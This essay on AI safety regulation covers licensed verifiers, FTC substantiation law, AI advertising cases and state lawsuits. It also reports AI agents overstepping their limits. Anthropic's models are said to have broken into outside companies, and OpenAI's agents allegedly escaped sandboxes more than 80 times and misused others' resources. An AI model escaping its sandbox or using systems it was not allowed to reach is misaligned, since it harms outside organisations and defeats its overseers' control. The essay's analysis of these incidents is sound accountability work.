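Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a stricter review by an independent verification organisation, which they would have to retain to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. These organisations would be similar to those California will designate, but federally licensed. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if, with them in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is very difficult, and a verifier that expects large benefits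 from AI could accept a large risk.

The procedure is better designed than the definition. The verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften a draft. The verifier would have to describe any limits on its access and, if new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, say so within seven days. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

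The developer would still choose its verifier from those with licences. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, and a congressional watchdog would report each year on whether the market is independent enough. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes" because the government could revoke their licences. They would face little other accountability, because the bill would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That protection might attract firms to a risky business, but it would weaken one of the usual penalties for careless auditing.

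In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) use the summer's hacking incidents to argue for the bill. Freedman is Fathom's chief executive, so this is partly an argument for the organisation's own idea. They note that Anthropic discovered only in a later review of its records that its models had broken into three outside companies months before. This is a strong argument for outside checks, because a duty to be truthful can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. However, a verifier might not have noticed either unless it had searched the same records.

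The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It applies only to the report that accompanies a model, so it would not cover a misleading launch announcement, and the developer must have known that the statement was inaccurate or gave a false impression. Another weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law could stop covering some of those models.

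None of this is in force. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

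The bill grew out of a broader June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The sponsors still want one national standard instead of differing state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Any federal law might therefore replace parts of California's and New York's laws as well as add to them.

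California's new audit laws will take years to have much effect. AB 1405 requires the state to open its register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits assess the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed AB 1405 and SB 813 because national and international standards are still developing, and it feared California would add a separate set. OpenAI supported both.

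Lau and colleagues report that a California law from September, SB 1119 (known as Adam's Law), requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have outsiders audit them for child safety. But California doesn't require an outside check of a developer's claim that its model can't help to build a biological weapon.

### How good the evidence has to be

Suppose a large developer sends its model 20 plainly worded requests about biological weapons, once each, and the model refuses them all. The developer publishes that result accurately, describes the test in full, and concludes that its safeguards are strong. But with no failures in 20 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and a determined attacker would use more effective prompts than plainly worded requests.

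In California, the developer has probably met its duty to publish, and it may have met its duty to test if its framework promised nothing more. The Attorney General could argue that "strong" was misleading and that no reasonable company would have relied on so small a test. That argument might succeed, but the state would have to make it after the release, and the law sets no standard for how many requests or what kind of attack would have been enough. Enforcers of New York's law will be in much the same position.

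The same test would be hard to defend under the EU's Act, even if the developer had described it perfectly, because the Act requires evaluations to be state of the art as well as documented. It is the only one of these laws that comes close to requiring reliable safety evidence. How close it comes depends on what the Commission accepts as state of the art, and evaluators still disagree about basic methods.

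## How advertising law demands proof of a claim

US advertising law requires a company to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. Lawyers call this evidence *substantiation*. The rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and it applies to AI software as well as to products like fruit juice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, has spent more than 50 years deciding how much evidence is enough, a question that California's SB 53 leaves open.

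An advertisement is deceptive if it conveys to buyers a claim that matters to them and is false, misleading or unsupported. The FTC considers each part of this test separately.

### What buyers think the claim means

The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement leaves. In *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2015), a federal appeals court explained that an advertisement makes a claim if "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would probably read it that way. The company's intent doesn't determine what the advertisement claims. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, is liable for the false one.

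Sellers need evidence for what their advertisements imply as well as what they state. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) acknowledged that a firm is unlikely to have evidence for a meaning it doesn't think its advertisement has. The FTC still expects firms to be aware of the reasonable interpretations, and says it will challenge only those.

The rule covers objective claims, which evidence can confirm or refute. A company needs proof to say that its juice reduces arterial plaque by 30%, but not to call the juice "delightful".

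### Whether the claim matters to them

A *material claim* is one that is likely to affect a buyer's choice or conduct. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, lists claims about performance, features, safety, price and effectiveness as examples. Companies don't always contest this part of the test. The makers of POM Wonderful pomegranate juice, for instance, did not dispute that their claims about heart disease and cancer mattered to buyers.

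The FTC also considers it material whether a company has evidence for its claims. When a company makes an objective claim about its product, buyers assume that the company has good reason to believe it, and they would rely on the claim less if they knew otherwise. A company that makes an unsupported claim therefore misleads its customers about the evidence, even if nobody can show that the claim itself is false.

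### A reasonable basis

The FTC developed this rule in a 1972 case against Pfizer. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Pfizer had advertised that one of its products would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC decided that a company needs a *reasonable basis* for such a claim, meaning enough evidence of the right kind. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) recounts the FTC's reasoning that a buyer shouldn't have to make an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product works. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the principle.

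*The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law-journal note on the decision, points out that under it an unsupported claim breaks the law even if it is true. Suppose a company that has never tested its paint advertises that the paint will last ten years, and it does. The company guessed correctly, but its customers took a risk they didn't know about. A rival could have made the same claim on a guess and been wrong, and buyers would have had no way to tell which company was right.

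Evidence that arrives later can still help the company. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, whether gaps in the original evidence mattered, and how broad an order to impose. It often declines to pursue a claim that later evidence has proved true, so it would probably not have acted against the lucky paint company, even though the company broke the law. But the FTC won't accept an entirely new study in place of the one the company should have had.

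The FTC uses six factors, known as the *Pfizer factors*, to decide how much evidence a claim needs.

| Factor | How it can change the evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A precise claim, or one about health or safety, usually needs more |
| Type of product | Buyers can judge some products for themselves, but not a drug |
| Consequences of a false claim | Serious harm calls for stronger evidence |
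| Benefits of a truthful claim | If the information is valuable, too strict a standard could keep it from buyers |
| Cost of developing evidence | A cheap test leaves little excuse for not running it |
| What experts consider reasonable | Professional practice provides a benchmark |

These factors can conflict. A claim that a food prevents cancer could do great harm if false and great good if true, and a proper trial would be expensive. The FTC weighs the factors case by case, so a company can't look up the number of tests it needs.

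### When the advertisement mentions proof

An advertiser makes an *efficacy claim* when it says that a product works, and an *establishment claim* when it says or implies, using words such as "tests prove", that science has shown that the product works. The FTC generally doesn't apply the Pfizer factors to establishment claims, so a company that says it has proof can't argue that proof would have cost too much.

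If an establishment claim names a kind of evidence, the company must have that evidence. For example, a company that says "two clinical trials show" must have two clinical trials. If the advertisement is vaguer, with a phrase like "medically proven" or pictures that suggest scientific backing, the company needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community. Mentioning a study doesn't always create an establishment claim, because a company can describe research in enough detail for readers to judge it without presenting it as convincing proof.

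FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". A typical definition of this is tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity when considered alongside everything else known on the subject, so a company can't rely on one favourable study if better studies contradict it.

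The phrase does not specify a number or type of tests, so a case can depend on what experts in the field accept. The FTC does not always win that argument, as in 2021, when a federal appeals court ruled against it in a case about the insulating power of a building wrap. Gordon (2021), in *FTC Put to the Test on Inadequate Testing Claims*, concludes that courts are often more flexible than the FTC about what counts as a reasonable basis.

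### The pomegranate case

POM Wonderful's advertisements show how a company can mislead people with real test results. By 2010, POM, its owners and an affiliated company had spent more than $35 million on over 100 studies at 44 institutions. According to the D.C. Circuit, the advertisements reported the findings selectively.

| Subject | What POM advertised | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial plaque | A 30% decrease, from a study with ten juice drinkers and nine controls | Two larger placebo-controlled studies, of 73 and 289 people, found no significant difference |
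| Blood flow to the heart | A 17% improvement in three months | Two of the three measures of blood flow showed no significant difference |
| Prostate cancer | A marker of tumour growth took 54 months to double, up from 15 | The study had no control group, and the patients' earlier treatment commonly has this effect |
| Erectile dysfunction | 47% of men reported improvement with juice, compared with 32% on a placebo | The only scientifically validated measure showed no significant benefit |

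In the last study, the favourable result came from a single question and had a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The validated measure used 15 questions and had a p-value of 0.72, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly three-quarters of the time. POM's press release named both measures but gave the result of only one.

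The FTC found 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items false or misleading. In some, POM had called the research "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", but the FTC decided that these words did little to change the positive impression. It might have decided differently if POM had stated plainly that the evidence was inconclusive.

Medical experts testified that a claim to treat or prevent these diseases needed at least one randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to the product or a comparison group. POM objected that such trials were too expensive. The court answered that POM needed them because of the claims it had chosen to make, and that it could have made a more modest claim and disclosed the limits of its research.

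The FTC had ordered POM to have two such trials before making any future disease claim, but the court reduced this to one. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect misleading advertising, but it does require a restriction on future advertising to be a reasonable fit for the problem. The court worried that always requiring two trials could keep truthful information about a useful product from the public, even if one excellent trial had convinced every expert.

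The FTC also didn't need to show that POM or its president meant to deceive anyone. Good faith is no defence when the FTC seeks only an order to stop, not money. SB 53, by contrast, exempts statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The FTC has applied these rules in three cases to AI companies' claims about their products' performance. Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv all settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the cases show what the FTC expects but not how a court would have ruled.

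Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text. It sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and said the tool also worked on text from other AI models.

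The students had also tested their model on non-academic writing and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-generated text was 74.5%, and it correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-generated text. An FTC press release from April 2025 gives 53% as the overall accuracy, but in the complaint that figure covers only the AI-generated text.

If both figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. On that assumption, the tool would have missed almost half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged relatively few human ones. Even a correct overall accuracy figure would not have shown buyers this difference.

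The final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep records of why it chose its testing methods, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the test data suited the tool's expected uses, along with any evidence that contradicts its claims. These requirements address leaked questions, selective reporting and poor validity, three of the main ways a safety score can mislead.

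Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC refused. It agreed that independent tests can help substantiate a claim, but thought the order already dealt with the problem. Workado may therefore still rely on its own tests if they are good enough.

### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

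IntelliVision sold facial-recognition software, mostly to other businesses, and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". It also told business customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no tests to support either claim.

Public evidence already contradicted IntelliVision's claims. The company had submitted its algorithms to NIST, the US standards agency, whose published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. On one measure of accuracy, IntelliVision wasn't among the 100 best performers. The company also claimed it had trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and created multiple variants of those images.

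People disagree about what it means for software to be unbiased, and the FTC did not choose a definition. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that it didn't have to, because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it and so needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates for different groups. This rule is demanding for broad words, but a company can avoid most of the burden by stating what it measured. IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias was even harder to support, because a test on a limited number of faces can show that a difference is small but not that it is exactly zero.

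The order in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* requires the company to have "competent and reliable testing" before it makes any claim about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias. Unlike Workado, which may also use other kinds of expert evidence, IntelliVision must have tests. It must record the dates, methods and results, the number of images and of different people in them, any changes to the images, and any information that calls the results into question. It may use third-party tests, but if it can't obtain all their records, it must keep those that are reasonably available.

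### Evolv's independent test

Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that the company had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After the stabbing, school officials raised the sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

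The two main claims conflicted because a more sensitive scanner finds more weapons but also flags more laptops and water bottles. Evolv might have found one setting that supported the claim about weapons and another that supported the claim about harmless items, but a school has to choose a single setting.

The FTC's second charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a research centre that Evolv had described as "fully independent". According to Ferguson's (2024) statement on the case, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page version.

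In a 2021 test at a football stadium in Ohio, Evolv's scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. The private report recommended "full-transparency to potential customers", according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising. PYMNTS reports that after the settlement, Evolv said the FTC had not challenged its technology's "fundamental effectiveness". That may be true, since a scanner can be useful without detecting every weapon, but Evolv had claimed more than that.

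The court order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its product's performance or about "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv would therefore need evidence that a test was independent before calling it independent, even if the reported score was correct.

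### Pieces Technologies' error rate

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled a similar case under state consumer-protection law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that the model makes up. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the state did not publish an error rate of its own.

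A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to substantiate. Even if a company found no severe errors, it would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. Reviewers would have to compare each summary with the patient's record and agree on which errors counted as severe.

The settlement requires Pieces either to explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. The FTC's orders guarantee hospitals neither, because a company can comply with them by keeping its evidence in its own files. A hospital that knows the definition of "severe" can at least judge whether the figure is relevant to its own question.

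### Competitors and the industry's own reviewers

Competitors can also challenge an advertisement under the Lanham Act, a federal law. They must usually show either that the claim is false or, often with a consumer survey, that it is likely to mislead buyers. Pointing out that the advertiser has no evidence is generally not enough, although some courts have made an exception for a claim with no support at all.

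"Tests prove" claims are easier for a competitor to attack because the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't establish what the advertisement says they do. It doesn't have to prove that the product performs worse than advertised. A rival juice company, for example, could have used the two larger studies to attack POM's claim about arterial plaque.

A rival often has the expertise to recognize a bad test and the money to sue over it. It can obtain internal documents through the court and may win damages or a share of the advertiser's profits. But it must show harm to its own sales or reputation, and consumers can't sue under this part of the Act. A rival that makes similar claims on similar evidence also has good reason not to sue.

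The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body run by BBB National Programs, is a cheaper alternative. It reviews complaints from competitors and advertisements that its own staff select. As at the FTC, the advertiser must have adequate evidence for its claims, so a challenger doesn't have to prove them false. For example, the division has reviewed advertising for an AI baby monitor, whose reliability parents can't easily test for themselves.

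Companies take part voluntarily, and the division can't fine them or award damages. If a company refuses to cooperate or to change its advertising, the division can refer the case to the FTC. The FTC makes its own decision, and under its 1984 policy a favourable ruling from a self-regulatory body doesn't protect a company from prosecution.

### The UK and the EU

The UK's advertising code, much like the FTC's rule, requires marketers to hold documentary evidence to prove an objective claim before publishing it. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry-funded regulator that applies the code, can ask to see the evidence and rule against the marketer if it is inadequate. It can't impose fines, but it can have an advertisement withdrawn and refer persistent offenders to the authorities. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority, a government regulator, has been able to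 fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, including the ban on misleading practices.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires every member state to let its courts or regulators demand evidence for a trader's factual claims. If the trader doesn't supply enough, the court or regulator may treat the claim as inaccurate. This shifts much of the burden of proof to the trader, who usually knows most about the product. Unlike the American and British rules, the directive doesn't expressly require the trader to have had the evidence before making the claim. A company could in principle make an untested claim and run the tests only after a regulator asked for evidence, as long as the results supported the claim.

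The directive covers sales to consumers. A separate directive on misleading advertising gives authorities a similar power over advertisements aimed at businesses, which matters for AI companies that sell mainly to other firms.

| Route | Who can start a case | What usually decides it | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | The agency | Whether the claim was false or lacked a reasonable basis when made | Order controlling future claims |
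| Lanham Act | A business harmed by the claim | Whether the claim was false or misleading | Court order, damages, profits |
| National Advertising Division | A competitor or the division itself | Whether the advertiser's evidence supports the claim | Recommendation, referral to the FTC |
| UK advertising code | Anyone who complains, or the regulator | Whether the advertiser held documentary evidence | Withdrawal of the advertisement |
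| EU directive | Depends on the member state | Whether the trader can supply adequate evidence | Court or regulator's order, fines |

### What a company stands to lose

An FTC order mostly controls what a company may say in future. Workado and IntelliVision must follow theirs for 20 years and show the FTC their records on request. If they make another unsupported claim of the kind the order covers, they could face civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. A first-time violator usually pays no penalty. The main exception is for companies that knowingly do something the FTC has found unlawful in an earlier case. In 2023, the agency sent notices about unsupported product claims to almost 700 companies so that it could seek such penalties from them later.

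For many years, the FTC had a more direct way to get money. It sued in federal court under Section 13(b) of its governing law and asked judges to make companies repay their customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) allows only injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. As Ferguson explains, the section also applies only to violations that are happening or about to happen.

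The FTC can still seek refunds for deceptive advertising under Section 19. It generally has to win an administrative case first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is harder to prove for a careless test than for a scam. A company that honestly relied on a badly designed benchmark might have to withdraw its claim but be allowed to keep the money it made from it.

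The Evolv settlement went about as far as Section 13(b) allows. Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 got 60 days to cancel and avoid future payments, but no refund of what they had already paid. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after using the first ones for more than 45 days. These schools presumably had a better chance to discover the faults themselves.

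Ferguson supported this remedy but thought it was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Another commissioner, Holyoak (2024), supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel, arguing that such a remedy was available only under Section 19. Workado's customers, some of whom had paid $49 a month for the detector, got less from the order in their case, which gave them an email explaining that the FTC said the company lacked proof.

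State laws can fill part of this gap because *AMG* limits only the FTC. Many state attorneys general can seek civil penalties or repayment for deceptive advertising, although Texas took no money from Pieces.

Enforcement is also slow, and most of it happens out of public view. IntelliVision made its claims about bias from late 2018 to early 2024, and the FTC announced its complaint in December 2024. In the 1970s, the FTC sometimes publicly demanded evidence from a whole industry, but it abandoned the practice in 1984 because it was expensive and produced few results. It now asks individual companies for evidence privately and rarely announces an investigation before finishing it. If a company's evidence satisfies the FTC, the public may never learn that the FTC checked it.

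## Applying the proof rule to safety results

Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv made their claims in ordinary sales material. A system card is harder to classify because the company publishes it to accompany a product, but it is also a long technical report aimed partly at researchers and regulators. Before applying the substantiation rule to a refusal rate in a system card, a court would have to decide whether the developer was advertising or reporting research.

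### Advertising or research

The First Amendment lets the government restrict *commercial speech* (mainly speech that promotes a sale) more than scholarship or public debate. A state can ban a misleading advertisement even if the advertiser honestly believed it. Scientists and campaigners have far more protection when they are wrong, partly because many would keep quiet if they had to prove every statement first.

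In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court considered pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease that a condom maker wanted to mail to the public. Although the pamphlets discussed public health, the Court treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they mentioned the company's products, and the company had a financial reason to send them. A system card describes a product and may help to sell it, but it doesn't look much like an advertisement, and the Court left open whether speech could be commercial without all three features.

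California's courts decide whether speech is commercial using a test from *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating the abuse of workers in its suppliers' Asian factories. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's consumer-protection laws, alleging that these replies contained false statements. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content, and ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial. Nike sold shoes, it was addressing people who might buy them or influence buyers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales.

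A developer's statements about its safety tests fit most of this description, but their purpose may not. A developer could argue that it publishes a system card to inform researchers, or because SB 53 requires it to report on catastrophic risk. This argument is more convincing for a technical appendix than for a summary on the company's website. Leading developers were also publishing system cards before SB 53 existed, which weakens the claim that they do so because of the law.

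The most helpful precedent for a developer is *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), from the federal appeals court in New York. ONY sold a drug that helps premature babies breathe. The maker of a competing drug paid for a study of hospital records, later published in a medical journal, that linked ONY's drug to an almost 50% higher likelihood of death. ONY sued for false advertising, arguing that the study's method was flawed. The court dismissed the case, holding that authors are not liable for false advertising if they draw conclusions from genuine data, describe the data and methods accurately, and address a question on which scientists legitimately disagree.

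ONY also complained that its competitors had used the study in promotional material. The court rejected this claim too, because the material did not misstate the article's conclusions. Accurately repeating a result to customers is therefore not enough to create liability.

A company can be liable for false advertising if it presents a scientific claim to customers without its context. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), PlastiPure had told customers in a sales brochure that Eastman's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. PlastiPure and a related company had published research on the subject in a scientific journal, and they argued that *ONY* protected them. A jury found their claims false or misleading, and another federal appeals court upheld the verdict. Eastman had sued over the advertisements, which left out the data and methods that a journal's readers would see.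 The court held that advertisers can't escape liability just because scientists still disagree about a claim.

If the hypothetical developer published its 495 refusals in a system card, along with the 500 requests, the grading rule and the test's known limits, a critic who sued over the test's design would struggle to win under *ONY*. If its sales team put "99%" on a slide for hospital buyers without the other information, the developer would be in much the same position as PlastiPure.

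Many real system cards might not qualify for *ONY*'s protection, which depends on an accurate account of the data and methods. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of elicitation. System cards also don't go through a journal's peer review. The ruling protects scientific conclusions, but not false statements about plain facts such as how many tests a company ran. A court would probably have to consider each statement in a 200-page card separately.

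### Whether buyers care about catastrophic risk

Few consumers read system cards, but businesses choosing a model may, and so may the journalists and reviewers who advise buyers. Under *Kasky*, people who are likely to pass a message on to buyers count as part of its audience. The FTC protects business customers as well as consumers, as its cases against IntelliVision and Evolv show.

A refusal rate matters to some of these buyers. A school that gives pupils a chatbot, for example, could face angry parents or a lawsuit if the chatbot explains how to make a drug. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, so the developer would have to show that buyers didn't care about the rate.

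It is less obvious that buyers care whether a model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. A company that uses the model to write invoices gets the same invoices either way and bears only a tiny share of the risk. A developer could argue that a test result about this risk informs the public but doesn't influence purchases.

I don't think this argument would usually succeed, because people often pay for qualities that don't affect how a product works. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed buyers to sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", although nobody said the locks were faulty. The FTC's guides on environmental marketing require evidence for claims whose benefits go mostly to other people. The FTC can also infer that a claim is material if the seller meant to make it. A developer that advertises its biology safeguards in a launch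 announcement would struggle to argue that customers don't care about them. The argument is stronger for a result that appears only deep in a long system card.

### Three ways to report 495 refusals

The developer's choice of words would decide how much evidence it needs.

| Wording | What a reasonable buyer could understand | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "This version refused 495 of 500 single messages in English, each sent once through our consumer app", with the requests and grading rule attached | The test happened as described, and the developer is not hiding worse results from similar tests | Full records of the test, confirmation of the version, a check of the grader, and a list of similar tests |
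| "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" | The product refuses about 99% of the harmful requests that people are likely to send | Tests on a representative range of requests, in every version and setting the claim covers |
| "Independently shown to be safe" | An outside body, free of the developer's influence, has proved that the model won't cause serious harm | A truly independent evaluator, and evidence that experts accept as proof of safety |

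The bare score is the easiest claim to support, but it can still mislead. The first row could be true even if the developer tried six sets of requests and reported only the best result. POM got into trouble for similar omissions. The developer could fix this by adding a sentence with the other five results.

"Refuses 99% of harmful requests" is an efficacy claim, so the Pfizer factors apply. The claim is precise and concerns safety, and most buyers can't check it themselves. Running more requests costs little for a company that has already built the model. These factors favour a demanding standard. What experts consider reasonable is less clear, because evaluators disagree about how hard a tester should try to get a harmful answer.

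A buyer might reasonably take the claim to mean "at least 99%". The original test can't support that, because its 95% confidence interval goes down to 97.7%. The developer would need a better score on a larger sample. With 1,592 refusals in 1,600 independent requests (99.5%), the lower limit would be just above 99%.

A larger sample wouldn't help if it didn't represent the use being advertised. A developer would repeat Workado's mistake if it tested single messages in a consumer app and advertised the result to businesses that use the API for long conversations. If a significant minority of buyers would also expect the claim to cover people who rephrase a request and try again, the developer needs evidence about those users too. It could avoid much of this work by adding "when asked once, in our consumer app" to the claim.

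"Independently shown to be safe" is an establishment claim, so the developer would need proof of both the result and the evaluator's independence. If the developer had helped design the test or edit the report, it would face the same objection the FTC raised against Evolv.

The developer might say that "safe" is *puffery*, vague praise that buyers know not to take literally. That defence is weak when the same sentence says that someone has "shown" the model is safe. I doubt that any developer could support the claim today, because experts have no agreed test for whether a general-purpose model is safe. The developer could instead make a claim that sounds less impressive but that it could prove, such as that a named firm sent the model 500 new requests and the model refused 480.

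### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its agents escaped control. The case concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not a published score. The deception claim therefore resembles the one in *Kasky*, which concerned Nike's descriptions of conditions in the factories that made its shoes.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI allegedly said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments) secure enough to stop the models from causing damage outside.

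The state alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public because OpenAI broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The company has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack to it.

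The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. When OpenAI learned of the incidents also matters for the deception claim. If it knew of dozens of escapes when it described its sandboxes as secure, that statement would be very hard to defend. If it discovered most of them later, the argument would be about whether it had good enough evidence at the time.

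California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or safety. It could win on that claim by showing that the testing was dangerous, without proving that anything OpenAI said was misleading.

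The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

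OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. These steps may reduce future danger and affect what the court orders, but neither they nor competitors' similar problems rebut the allegation that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

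The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Separately from this lawsuit, California law gives the Attorney General a power that resembles the FTC's substantiation rule. The office can demand the evidence behind a company's factual advertising claims and, if the evidence is inadequate, ask a court to stop the claims. Private plaintiffs can't make that demand, so they have to prove that a claim is false or misleading. The Attorney General could use this power to challenge an advertised refusal rate without first proving it wrong. Using it on a system card would raise the question of whether the card is advertising. The lawsuit might help answer that, but it is only a few weeks old, and no court has ruled on its allegations.

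### Florida's case and the other state lawsuits

Florida's lawsuit is more directly about whether OpenAI tested its product well enough. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The alleged deceptions include a false representation that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing".

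To support this, Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google and replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Florida quotes an employee who said that colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. It also alleges that OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later admitted that the testing had been "squeezed". When these accounts first appeared in 2024, OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners on safety.

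Much of this comes from press reports, so Florida will need documents or witnesses to prove it. The length of the evaluation isn't conclusive either. A week is enough time to send a model thousands of automated requests, but not to learn how it affects a vulnerable person over months of conversation. Florida alleges that several people who came to harm were using GPT-4o.

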